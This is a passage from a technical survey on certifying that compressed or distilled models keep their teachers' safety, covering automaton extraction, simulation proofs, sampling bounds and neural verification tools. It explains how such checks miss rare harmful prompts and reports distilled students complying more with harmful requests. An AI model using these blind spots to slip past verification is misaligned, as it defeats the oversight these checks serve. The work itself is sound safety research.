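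*Towards Efficient Active Learning of PDFA* (Mayr, Yovine and colleagues, 2022) had already combined intervals with a faster data structure, a decision tree that replaces the table. Each branching point holds a continuation to try after a prefix, and the network's output determines which branch the prefix follows until it reaches a state. On randomly generated automata, this was orders of magnitude faster than using a table with a tolerance.

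Weiss and colleagues note that intervals can separate nearly equal probabilities that fall on either side of an edge. With ten intervals, 0.199 and 0.201 count as different, although 0.101 and 0.199 count as the same. A more serious problem is that both methods compare one token at a time. Suppose two distributions each divide their probability equally among ten tokens, with no token in common. No token's probability differs by more than 0.1, so a tolerance of 0.1 treats the two distributions as alike.

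### Sizes and errors

Weiss and colleagues tested their method on small recurrent networks. Some were trained on simple artificial languages, and others on data from SPiCe, a sequence-prediction competition that includes natural language, software and biology. The table shows a selection of the results, and its last column gives the share of positions at which the automaton and the network rank different tokens as most likely to come next.

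| Network's training data | Tokens in the vocabulary | States extracted | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial language with 9 states | 2 | 9 | 0% |
| SPiCe 0 | 4 | 4,988 | 8.4% |
| SPiCe 1, tolerance 0.1 | 20 | 1 | 37.6% |
| SPiCe 1, tolerance 0.05 | 20 | 152 | 9.3% |
| SPiCe 6 | 60 | 5,000 | 59.3% |
| SPiCe 10 | 20 | 4,987 | 65.1% |

On the simple languages, the method recovered the original structure exactly, often in about a minute. On the competition data, it almost never completed step 4, and it usually stopped only because it had reached the limit of 5,000 prefixes. For SPiCe 6, a table of which token tends to follow the previous four tokens did much better, with 28.5% disagreement, but it needed 127,817 entries.

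The one exception was SPiCe 1 with a tolerance of 0.1, where the search found no counterexample to a single-state automaton. The search accepted this automaton as a match even though it ignores all previous tokens and disagreed with the network about more than a third of the most likely tokens. With 20 tokens, most probabilities are so small that a tolerance of 0.1 can hide large differences. The second attempt halved the tolerance and removed the algorithm's usual rule of ignoring unlikely tokens.

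In most runs the algorithm did not explore tokens with a probability below 0.01, because following every unlikely token would fill the automaton with what Weiss and colleagues call "junk" states. That rule is sensible for a compact description of typical behaviour, but it matters for safety. If an assistant has a 0.005 probability of resetting a password without a check, an algorithm with this cutoff does not explore what happens next.

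Carrasco, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning*, moved from recurrent networks to GPT-2 but restricted what it could write. In one task it had to complete "The man was trained in" or "The woman was trained in" with one of ten fields, and they kept only the two most likely. The answers depended on how the software divided words into tokens. When "medicine" was a single token, it was the most likely field for both the man (0.57) and the woman (0.65), but when the software split it into "med", "ic" and "ine", art was the most likely for both (0.72 and 0.80). The extracted automaton therefore describes the network together with its tokeniser and restrictions, and a certificate based on it would cover only that combination.

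In another task, GPT-2 wrote decimal numbers between 0 and 1. When it could use only the ten digits, standard statistical tests found no difference between the distributions of 10,000 numbers from the automaton and 10,000 from GPT-2. When it could use all 994 of its numeric tokens, a coarse test still found no difference, but finer tests found a clear one. The intervals may be partly responsible, because with 100 intervals all positive probabilities below 0.01 count as the same, and a distribution over 994 tokens can consist entirely of such values.

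Their method has one feature that is useful for safety. It never merges a probability of zero with a positive one, however small. If truncated sampling prevents the model from writing a certain token after some prefix, a correct merge preserves that restriction.

Finite models can also stand in for agents that act in a physical or simulated environment. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes* (2022), Florent Delgrange, Ann Nowé and Guillermo Pérez train a network to compress a continuous environment into a finite model, and distil a learned policy (a rule for choosing actions) into one that works on the finite model's states. They then use sampled runs to estimate a bound on how far the finite model departs from the environment. A developer can check the finite model with standard tools and apply the result to the environment,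 within that error. But the bound is an average over the states the policy usually visits, so the finite model can be badly wrong about a dangerous state the policy rarely reaches.

In *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation* (2023), Honghua Zhang, Meihua Dang and colleagues trained a hidden Markov model on text sampled from the language model GPT-2. A hidden Markov model is a finite Markov chain whose states can't be observed directly and whose output depends on the current state. The team used its model to steer GPT-2 towards text containing required words. The method doesn't need a proven match between the two models, because the software enforces the requirement as GPT-2 writes. If the hidden Markov model approximates GPT-2 poorly, the text reads less well but still contains the words.

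A developer can also fit a finite Markov chain to an agent's logs by assigning each step to one of a few states and counting the transitions. But one state can combine situations in which the agent behaves differently. Suppose the logs of the bank's assistant contain 10,000 refusals to reset a password. The assistant never gives in after the first four refusals in a conversation, but gives in half the time after the fifth. Only 100 of the refusals are fifth refusals, so in the fitted chain the probability of giving in after any refusal is 50/10,000, or 0.005. The chain therefore gives a customer who asks again after each of five refusals about a 2.5% chance of success, when the true chance is 50%.

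### What a sound certificate needs

Let A be the abstraction of the student and B the abstraction of the teacher. A certificate for the student then needs a chain of three simulations:

student ≾ A ≾ B ≾ teacher.

Simulation is transitive, so the links together show that the teacher simulates the student. The middle link compares two finite models, so a computer can check it. Extracted automata are deterministic, so any given text leads to exactly one state in each. Even if both have 5,000 states, there are at most 25 million pairs to examine.

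The outer links are harder because each connects an abstraction to a network. If we order the labels by harm, then in every context A must be at least as harmful as the student, and B must be no more harmful than the teacher. Otherwise the student could pass because A understates the student's harm or B overstates the teacher's.

The next table shows what this means for an abstraction that merges two contexts into one state. "Any help" is the probability that the model gives any help, harmful or not, with a dangerous request.

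| Context | Teacher: any help | Teacher: harm | Student: any help | Student: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Value in a sound abstraction | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

The last row lists the teacher's lowest value and the student's highest. The student's values are below the teacher's, so this state passes the check for the next reply.

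Merging can also cause false alarms. Suppose that in the second context neither model ever does harm. The student still does no more harm than the teacher in either context. But the teacher's lowest probability of harm is now 0, and the student's highest is still 0.01, so the check fails. Keeping the two contexts in separate states would prevent this false alarm but make the automaton larger.

Weiss and colleagues average the values of the prefixes in a state, weighting each by how likely the network is to write it. Extraction doesn't normally use the highest or lowest value. Suppose the network never does harm after many ordinary prefixes, but does harm with probability 0.09 after one unusual prefix. A tolerance of 0.1 allows all of them to share a state. If the unusual prefix has one ten-thousandth of the weight, the automaton's probability of harm in that state is 0.000009, but an attacker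 who types that prefix gets harm from the network 9% of the time.

Taking the highest and lowest values among the prefixes in the table would not be enough either, because a state stands for every prefix that leads to it and the algorithm has queried only a few of these. Weiss and colleagues guarantee that the automaton agrees with the network, within the tolerance, on the prefixes in the table, however early the algorithm stops. For all other texts, the guarantee depends on step 4.

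Engineers often handle this kind of uncertainty by replacing a probability with an interval and allowing any value within it. This is sound for the student's model A, because it adds behaviour that the teacher's model B must match. It is unsound for B, where uncertainty should make the check harder for the student to pass. Suppose a developer knows only that the teacher's probability of harm is between 0 and 0.05. If B may take any value in that range, a student that does harm with probability 0.05 passes, even if the teacher's true probability is 0.02.

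### Is the teacher needed at all?

Once a developer has an abstraction A that provably overstates the student, they can check safety requirements on A directly. If the probability of a leak in A is at most 0.01, the student's is too. The teacher's abstraction adds work and gives the check two more chances to fail, so the objection to using it is right for any requirement that the developer can write down.

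The teacher can still be useful when nobody has written the requirement down. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) considers moving a controller from an old system to a new one. The old controller may be good for many reasons that are hard to put into words, so a complete specification is hard to extract. Engineers don't need one if the new system provably imitates the old one.

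However, a developer who can't say what makes the teacher good can't rank replies by harm either, because the ranking might leave out what matters. They have to check that the student's outputs equal the teacher's or stay close to them, which also rejects improvements.

The teacher can also matter because it is the model we have safety evidence for. A bank may have used the teacher for a year without a serious complaint, while the student is a week old. If we proved a simulation between the two, the evidence from that year about the teacher's failure rate would apply to the student too. Whether extraction can supply such a proof depends on what we can learn from samples.

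### What 10,000 trials without a failure show

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and see no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.0003. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 0.0003. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of 3/n.

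| Independent trials without a failure | Bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.006 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 |
| 1 million | 0.000003 |
| 3 million | 0.000001 |

The trials have to be independent. Ten thousand messages from a hundred long conversations give much weaker evidence than ten thousand separate conversations, because messages in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together.

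The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. If one prompt in a million makes the student leak a password, a test of 10,000 random prompts will miss it 99% of the time. The bound of 0.0003 is still correct for random prompts, but it doesn't limit how often an attacker who has found that prompt can trigger the leak.

The same reasoning applies to step 4 of extraction. Weiss and colleagues limited each search for a counterexample to 500 samples. If none of the 500 contains a counterexample, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.6% of texts drawn the same way contain one. Repeated searches weaken this conclusion because each new automaton might pass by luck. If 20 inadequate automata each have a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 64%. A developer can compensate by drawing more samples in each round.

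Sampling is more useful for the student's abstraction, A, than for the teacher's, B. A needs an upper bound on the student's harm rate, which trials without a failure provide. B needs a lower bound on the teacher's harm rate, because B must not be more harmful than the teacher. If the teacher did harm in 100 of 10,000 trials, its harm rate is at least about 0.008 with 95% confidence. If it never did harm, the trials give no lower bound above zero, so B must be harmless, and the student passes only if A is harmless too.

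This largely defeats the purpose of using the teacher's good record. The better the record, the less harm B may contain. If the record is perfect, the developer has to prove that the student never does harm, and a developer who could prove that would not need the teacher. Comparing the two models in the same context avoids this problem because it can show that the student's rate of harm is no higher than the teacher's without establishing either rate.

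### Learning the relation itself

Nadali and colleagues take this more direct approach for control systems such as cars, whose states are lists of real numbers. They train one neural network to score pairs of states, one from each system. A pair counts as related if its score is at least 0.5 and the two systems' outputs differ by no more than a permitted error. A second network chooses the simulating system's input so that it matches the other system's next step. For language models, the counterpart of this second network would make the teacher's open choices, such as its sampling settings.

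Good results in training don't prove that the relation holds everywhere, so the method adds conditions that a program can check. The program covers the space of pairs with a grid and tests each grid point with a safety margin. It relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change, to cover the pairs between grid points. In the car example, related grid points must score at least 0.8, no pair is more than 0.001 from a grid point, and the score changes by at most 23 per unit of distance. The score can therefore fall by at most 0.023 between grid points, which keeps it well above 0.5. Similar calculations cover the next states and the outputs. Training continues until all the conditions hold, and a theorem then guarantees that the outputs stay within the permitted error for ever.

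They treat starting states on the same principle as the chain of abstractions, using a slightly too large set for the system being simulated and a slightly too small one for the system that simulates it.

The examples are small. One pairs a car model with three state variables with a car model with five, and training took 20 minutes. The other pairs a single pendulum, with two state variables, with a double pendulum, with four, and training took 12 hours. Failed training doesn't show that no relation exists.

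The reported figures for the car also do not show that the example meets the theorem's conditions, though the theorem may be correct. A grid with the stated spacing of 0.002 would need about 4 × 10²¹ points to cover all the pairs with similar outputs, but the training set contains 5 × 10⁷.

Nadali and colleagues acknowledge that the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The last-position state of the smallest GPT-2 has 768 numbers, so a grid with only two values for each would have about 10²³¹ points. Their systems are deterministic, so a version for language models would have to find weight functions as well.

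A formula can cover more states than any grid. In *Probabilistic Bisimulation for Parameterized Anonymity and Uniformity Verification*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2025) study protocols that work for any number of participants. In one, three or more people learn whether the number of 1s among their secret bits is odd or even, without revealing who holds which bit. The researchers' program finds bisimulations for small groups, guesses a general pattern and then checks whether the pattern is a bisimulation for groups of every size. This check always gives an answer, although no algorithm can decide in general whether a bisimulation exists.

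The method works only if all transition probabilities are multiples of some fixed amount and finite automata can describe the states and transitions. A trained network comes with no such description, so the method is better suited to the software around a model, such as a protocol that lets any number of agents exchange messages.

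## What have formal comparisons of compressed neural networks achieved?

Some researchers compare the original and compressed networks directly, without extracting a finite model from either. They relate the networks' neurons or outputs instead of the states of two processes. Most of this work concerns feedforward networks, which compute one output from one input and then stop, so there are no later steps to match. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant called the bias, and applies an activation function to the total. This function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones with zero.

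### Merging neurons that always agree

*Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) defines a bisimulation that groups neurons within each layer. Two neurons may share a group if they have the same activation function, the same bias and the same total incoming weight from each group in the previous layer. For example, suppose two neurons in the first hidden layer form a group, so their values are always equal. One neuron in the next layer gives them weights of 1 and 3, and another gives them weights of 2 and 2. Both totals are 4, so these two next-layer neurons also always have equal values if their biases, activation functions and total weights from every other group match. The reduced network replaces each group with one neuron and uses the totals as its weights. If no input or output neurons are merged, it gives the same output as the original network for every input.

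For Markov chains, bisimulation compares the probabilities of moving from a state to each group of states. The version for neurons compares incoming weights instead, because a neuron's value depends only on the layers before it.

Prabhakar's algorithm finds the smallest equivalent network of this kind by starting with large groups of neurons and splitting any group whose members don't match. It takes time of order n̂(m + n log n), where n is the number of neurons, m the number of connections and n̂ the number of neurons left at the end. Checking an existing grouping takes one pass over the connections. Both take a tiny fraction of the time a simulation check needs, because even a large language model has vastly fewer connections than contexts. But Prabhakar acknowledges that in many networks few neurons can be merged, and the paper reports no experiments.

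Ressi, Romanello and colleagues (2024), in *Compressing neural networks via formal methods*, point out that Prabhakar's condition coincides with exact lumpability, an established method for merging states of a Markov chain without changing its behaviour. They extend it to neurons whose values are proportional. If neuron A's incoming weights and bias are twice neuron B's, A's output is also twice B's, because ReLU(2y) = 2·ReLU(y). A developer can then delete A and add twice its outgoing weights to B's. The network's output stays the same for every input, and the method needs no data or retraining.

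The same trick fails for a neuron whose weights are the sum of two others' weights. If the weighted inputs of those two neurons total 3 and −2, the third neuron outputs ReLU(3 − 2) = 1, but the first two outputs add up to 3 + 0 = 3. Replacing the third neuron with that sum is exact only when the other two totals have the same sign.

Ressi and colleagues tested their method on layers that they had deliberately made redundant. In one experiment they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, kept 32 of the 128 neurons in one layer, and overwrote the other 96 with combinations of those 32. They then retrained the rest of the network to recover its accuracy. When all the layer's weights were positive, removing the 96 neurons didn't change the output. When the weights had mixed signs, accuracy fell quickly as they removed neurons. The experiments confirm the theory, but they don't measure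 how much exact redundancy an ordinary trained network contains.

### A tolerance for each neuron

Prabhakar also defines an approximate version, in which biases and total incoming weights within a group may differ by up to δ. *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks* (2023) describes an implementation that clusters neurons whose individual incoming weights and biases all differ by at most δ, then picks a random member to represent each cluster.

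Prabhakar proves a bound on the resulting error. At each layer, the error grows by a factor of up to 2a, and merging adds a new error of up to b. Here a is the number of neurons in the widest layer times the largest weight (for ReLU), and b is at least δ. After k layers, the total is at most

b·((2a)ᵏ − 1)/(2a − 1).

The printed theorem has 2/a where the proof's recursion gives 2a.

For a network with six hidden layers of 50 neurons and a largest weight of 0.5, 2a is 50 and k is 7, counting the output layer, so the bound is more than 10¹⁰ times δ. Guaranteeing an output error of at most 0.01 would require a δ below one trillionth, which would allow hardly any more merging than the exact method. The bound is loose because it assumes that every weight is as large as the largest and that all the errors add up in the same direction.

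### Computing the largest difference

The alternative is to ignore individual neurons and bound the difference between the outputs. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) defines the approximate bisimulation error of two networks as the largest difference between their outputs when both receive the same input from a chosen region. This is much simpler than the relations in earlier sections because it compares only final outputs.

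One method compares a network with its compressed version by building a merged network that contains both. The two networks receive the same input and run side by side. If one has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values through unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other. A reachability tool then computes a set containing every output the merged network can produce for inputs in a given region, and the largest value in that set bounds the difference. The two networks can have different numbers of layers and neurons, so the method works for distilled students as well as quantised ones.

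Xiang and Shao formally compared compressed networks with their originals on ACAS Xu, a collection of 45 small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Each original has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. They trained compressed versions with two hidden layers of ten neurons and examined one safety property on 27 of the networks. The output errors between the compressed and original networks ranged from 0.0013 to 0.18. If a compressed network stays out of the unsafe region by more than its output error, the original must be safe too.

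This settled 18 of the 27 cases. Of the other nine originals, six were safe and three were unsafe, but the error was too large to tell them apart. Some networks were much faster to verify when compressed, such as one that took 0.7 seconds instead of 92. But the nine unsettled networks still need a full check and account for about 80% of the original verification time, so the total saving is only about a fifth. Xiang and Shao also do not separately list the time needed to compute the errors, which requires analysing a merged network that contains the original.

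These comparisons use the student to prove a property of the teacher. A developer who has already verified the teacher can instead use the same error bound to verify the student. If the teacher's outputs stay more than ε away from the unsafe region and the student's outputs are always within ε of the teacher's, the student is safe. A record of passed tests doesn't establish that the teacher has this margin.

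Other methods also shrink a network to make it easier to verify. *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* describes a way to reduce a network so that verifying the smaller network also verifies the original. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (2025) describes a reduction method with an adjustable bound on the error.

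The solver in *MUC-G4* (2025) verifies the original network first and records conflicts, which are combinations of assumptions that cannot all hold. It then uses these conflicts to shorten the search when it verifies the quantised or pruned version. Compression changes the weights and may make a previously impossible combination possible, so an old conflict can guide the new proof but cannot simply replace it. This approach proves one stated property of the compressed network and gives no general guarantee that this network behaves like the original.

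### Using the error during distillation

*Guaranteed Quantization Error Computation for Neural Network Model Compression* (Cooke, Mo and Xiang, 2023) uses merged networks to bound the error from quantisation. Once developers can compute the largest difference, they can try to reduce it. *Compression Repair for Feedforward Neural Networks Based on Model Equivalence Evaluation* (2024) finds the inputs on which the original and compressed networks disagree and retrains the compressed network on samples from them.

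Chen, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Bisimulation Relation Restoration for Neural Networks Based On Knowledge Distillation*, aim to reduce the approximate bisimulation error through distillation. They repeat an established calculation showing that, at a high temperature, the gradient of the distillation loss is roughly proportional to the difference between the two networks' logits, so distillation comes close to minimising the squared difference between logits. They infer that it can also minimise the approximate bisimulation error.

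Lowering the training loss does not necessarily lower the error, because the loss is an average over training inputs and the error is a maximum over a whole region. The procedure partly compensates for this. After each round of distillation, it recomputes the maximum, finds inputs with large differences, corrects their target outputs and adds them to the training data. In the only experiment, the teacher was a randomly generated network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the student had two hidden layers of five. The largest difference fell by 36%, from 0.107 to 0.069. The method is encouraging, but this teacher is very different from a trained language model.

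### Cancelling what the two networks share

A merged network can be hard to analyse accurately. Many verification tools save time by tracking only an interval of possible values for each neuron, which loses the connection between the two networks. *ReluDiff* (Paulsen, Wang and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with the functions 2.1x and 2x, where x is between −1 and 1. Their difference is 0.1x, which always lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. But a tool that computes the separate intervals [−2.1, 2.1] and [−2, 2] and then subtracts them gets [−4.1, 4.1], because the subtraction allows x to take different values in the two functions.

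Their remedy, differential verification, processes the two networks together and tracks the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons. For layer k, let Wₖ and bₖ be the original's weights and biases, W′ₖ and b′ₖ the compressed network's, x the original's values in the previous layer, and d the differences in that layer. The new difference before ReLU is

(Wₖ − W′ₖ)·x + W′ₖ·d + (bₖ − b′ₖ).

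The first and last terms are the new error caused by changed weights and biases, and the middle term carries the existing error forward. What the two networks share cancels out, and ReLU can reduce the remaining difference but not increase it.

If the networks are identical, every term is zero, so the proof is immediate. Paulsen and colleagues tested this case, and ReluDiff proved in less than a second that a network matches itself. Of two established tools for single networks, DeepPoly could not prove it, and ReluVal timed out after several hours.

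When the first pass doesn't give a tight enough bound, ReluDiff looks for a counterexample by sampling. If it finds none, it divides the input region and tries again on each part. Smaller regions help because a neuron's input is more likely to stay on one side of zero, where ReLU is linear. Paulsen and colleagues tested 842 properties of networks for collision avoidance, digit recognition and recognition of human activities. ReluDiff proved 745, and no competing tool proved more than 413.

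ReluDiff still loses information at neurons whose totals can be either positive or negative, because it replaces formulas with fixed numbers there. Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, keep a formula that depends on the inputs instead. For some of these neurons they also introduce a new symbol for the difference, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. They show the effect on a small network with two inputs between −2 and 2, whose weights they round to whole numbers:

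| Method | Bounds on compressed output minus original output |
|---|---|
| Analyse each network separately, then subtract | −21.83 to 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 to 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, formulas only | −1.97 to 1.42 |
| NeuroDiff, formulas and new symbols | −1.65 to 1.18 |

On 49 networks, NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to five times more accurate.

These tools are meant to prove that the difference is small in both directions, but they give separate upper and lower bounds. If the output were a risk score, a developer could use only the upper bound. In the last row of the table, the upper bound guarantees that the compressed network's score is never more than 1.18 above the original's. This would be a one-way check similar to simulation, but with a tolerance.

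### Similarity on a stated fraction of inputs

All these methods reject a compressed network if its output differs too much from the original's on a single input. Li and colleagues consider this too strict for many applications. Suppose one compressed network exceeds the permitted difference on 0.5% of inputs and another on 10%. Worst-case verification rejects both. Their framework, SimCert, requires only that |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for at least a fraction γ of the inputs in a region. They call γ a confidence level, but it isn't statistical confidence from a sample. SimCert computes a lower bound on the fraction from the networks' weights.

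SimCert also defines a certified radius. It starts from a reference input, such as an image, and lets chosen pixels vary by up to r in either direction, with every value in that range equally likely. The certified radius is the largest r for which SimCert can prove that the two networks stay within ε of each other with probability at least γ.

#### Pruned neurons

SimCert propagates differences in the same way as NeuroDiff. When pruning has removed a neuron, SimCert replaces it with a dummy neuron whose value is always zero, so that the layers of the two networks still match. The difference at that position is then the value of the original neuron.

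This *zero-padding* is a smaller advance than Li and colleagues suggest. They present it as an improvement on tools that cannot handle pruned networks, but Paulsen and Wang had already noted that NeuroDiff can represent a removed neuron by setting its incoming weights to zero. Li and colleagues also use NeuroDiff in their own experiments to compute worst-case radii for pruned networks.

#### From linear bounds to a probability

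The propagation gives two linear functions of the input, one always below the true difference and the other always above it. Their averages are easy to compute if the inputs vary independently. SimCert must then bound how often either function goes beyond ε.

An earlier framework for single networks, PROVEN, does this with Hoeffding's inequality. If a random quantity Z has a range of length K, the probability that it exceeds its average by at least t is at most exp(−2t²/K²). This uses only the range of Z. Li and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality instead:

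exp(−t² / (2σ² + 2Mt/3)),

where σ² is the variance and M the largest possible deviation from the average. Compressed networks usually differ only slightly from their originals, so the variance should be small and the bound tighter.

In one example, the networks have a single input x, uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, and the difference between their outputs lies between 0.09x − 0.45 and 0.03x + 0.40. Hoeffding's inequality shows that the outputs are within 0.5 of each other with probability at least 0.139, and Bernstein's inequality raises this lower bound to 0.236.

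But with one input, we can calculate the probabilities exactly. The upper function never exceeds 0.43, so it always stays within the limit. The lower function is at least −0.5 whenever x is at least −0.556, which has probability 0.778. Both inequalities therefore lose most of what the linear bounds prove. For the upper function, Bernstein's inequality is looser than Hoeffding's, allowing a 2.1% chance of exceeding ε rather than 0.4%, when the true chance is zero. With dozens of inputs the exact calculation is harder, though numerical methods might still be more accurate than either inequality.

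#### Results

On the 45 ACAS Xu networks, SimCert gave a narrower range for the probability of similarity than Hoeffding's inequality did, most clearly when ε was smallest (0.01). Li and colleagues also tested networks with 1,024 neurons per layer on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and let 15 pixels vary. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. At a γ of 99.99%, the average certified radius rose from 0.021 to 0.032 for the three-layer network and from 0.012 to 0.017 for the four-layer one.

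The largest network had five layers of 2,048 neurons and classified the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues pruned it by different amounts and let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary:

| Pruned | Permitted difference ε | Radius for all inputs | Radius for 99.99%, Hoeffding | Radius for 99.99%, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.467 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.330 | 0.372 |
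| 10% | 0.100 | 0.299 | 0.324 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.120 | 0.368 | 0.401 | 0.439 |

The radius is larger at 15% pruning than at 10% partly because Li and colleagues also allowed a larger difference. SimCert's radius is 8.7% to 20% larger than the worst-case radius. The paper's discussion lists the smallest gain as 15.7%, which doesn't match the first row.

For safety, SimCert's probabilistic guarantee seems worse than a worst-case one. Its radius is at most a fifth larger, and it gives no guarantee for one input in 10,000, where the two networks may differ by any amount. Random noise would rarely hit those inputs, but an attacker would search for them. SimCert is more useful where the inputs are random, as with sensor noise, or where worst-case verification fails completely.

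The CIFAR-10 network has about 23 million weights, which is large for this kind of work, but each certificate covers only small changes to 30 of the 1,024 pixels in one photograph. Li and colleagues leave transformers and distilled students to future work.

### From one output to a whole text

Suppose someone extended these methods to a language model and proved that, in every context, each of the student's logits is within 0.01 of the teacher's. By the log-ratio bound from the section on approximate matching, each token's log-probability would then be within 0.02 of the teacher's. Over 500 tokens these differences can add up to 10, so the student could be up to e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the teacher to write a harmful text. If the teacher writes one once in a million times, the student might do so once in 45.

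| Largest difference between logits | Growth over 50 tokens | Growth over 500 tokens | Growth over 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 55 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 2 × 10¹⁷ |
| 0.015 | 4.5 | 3.3 million | 10²⁶ |

The last row uses the smallest difference that Li and colleagues permitted in their CIFAR-10 experiments. That difference is negligible for an image classifier, which produces one answer per image. Over 500 tokens, however, it allows the compressed model to have any rate of harm if the teacher does harm one time in a million.

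The factor of 22,000 is a worst case that assumes the teacher gives every token of the harmful text a low probability. If δ is the largest difference between logits, the log-probability of a token with teacher probability p rises by at most 2δ(1 − p), so likely tokens gain little. For example, if δ is 0.01 and the teacher gives each token of a 500-token text a probability of 0.9, the text's probability grows by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. Much of a fluent text is predictable once it has begun, so a certificate that used the teacher's probabilities could be far tighter. It would still have to allow for harmful texts in which the teacher gives every token a low probability.

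A guarantee for only a fraction of contexts would be much weaker. If the bound on logits holds in 99.99% of the student's contexts, the probability of at least one uncovered context over 500 tokens can be as high as 5%, and the student's logits in that context are unrestricted.

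## Do distilled and compressed models keep their teachers' behaviour in practice?

None of the formal methods above yet covers a full-size language model, so evidence about real students comes from running them and comparing their behaviour with their teachers'. Quantised models usually stay close to the original, although they change more answers than one would expect from their scores. Distilled students differ more, and in several studies they became more likely to answer harmful requests.

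### Answers that change while the score stays level

Two models with equal scores can disagree on many questions, as the opening section showed. Researchers call an answer a *flip* when compression changes it from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) tested six quantisation schemes on seven tasks. Every scheme kept accuracy within 2% of the 16-bit original, but five flipped many answers, up to 13.6% in the worst case. The exception stored weights in 8 bits and kept the values passing between layers at 16 bits. Dropping layers and pruning weights also produced flips while accuracy on a general-knowledge benchmark held steady.

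Gains and losses can cancel because compression mainly changes answers in which the model had low confidence. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Proskurina and colleagues in which 4-bit quantisation did most damage where the full model already had low confidence. If a model gives two answers nearly equal probability, a small change in its weights can switch its choice from wrong to right or from right to wrong. A decision to refuse a request can be just as close, and a benchmark of factual questions would not measure how many refusals had changed.

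Answers can also stay the same while their probabilities change. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) quantised a model that answers yes-or-no questions about images to 4 bits. Only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped, and accuracy barely changed. But the model's scores could shift towards the output it gives when average values replace the image, so it was relying less on the image.

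Almeida Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models with the originals, token by token, giving both the same preceding text at every position. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the average total variation distance between the two models' next-token distributions, with a median ratio of 1.05. Developers usually report KL divergence, which predicts these changes less reliably. In comparisons between copies of different models on different texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had the larger share of changed tokens in 11% of cases, compared with 1% for the copy with the lower total variation distance.

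These measurements also show how far real models are from the guarantees discussed earlier. Simple rounding to 4 bits gave a median divergence of 0.108 nats per token, more than ten times the 0.01 nats in the earlier example. If text sampled from the original model gave a similar average, the divergence over 500 tokens would be 54 nats, and the general bounds would guarantee practically nothing. With 2-bit weights, the most likely token changed in 94% to 100% of cases.

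Some flips have nothing to do with compression, because a model can change a few answers when it runs on different software, after a restart or in a different batch. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond this background level. Without this correction, a researcher would blame quantisation for rounding effects that the original model also has.

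### Distilled students are further from their teachers

*Neural Network Compression* (Mason-Williams, 2024) found that quantised and pruned networks were functionally similar to their originals, but that distilled students differed from their teachers about as much as independently trained networks differ from one another. A likely reason is that quantisation and pruning start from the teacher's own weights, whereas a distilled student usually starts from different weights and learns only from the teacher's outputs.

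A distilled student picks up something from its teacher, but it doesn't closely copy the teacher's behaviour. In experiments described below, students of different teachers behave differently even though they learned from answers to the same questions. Mason-Williams concludes that distillation is not a compression method and that no knowledge passes from teacher to student, which goes too far as a general claim.

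### Refusals and harmful answers after distillation

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three models into smaller students from the same families. The students already had safety training, and the distillation data was about 15,000 harmless instructions. Some students were trained on these instructions as plain text and others on the instructions in a chat template, which marks where each speaker's turn begins. The table shows how often each student complied with harmful requests from two benchmarks. The last column is for students trained on the same data without a teacher.

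| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat template | No teacher, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |
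| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |

With the chat template, every student became more compliant. In half the rows, training without a teacher did slightly more damage than distillation, which suggests that much of the damage comes from retraining a model that had already learned to refuse. The results compare each student with the same model before retraining, so they don't show whether any student became more harmful than its teacher.

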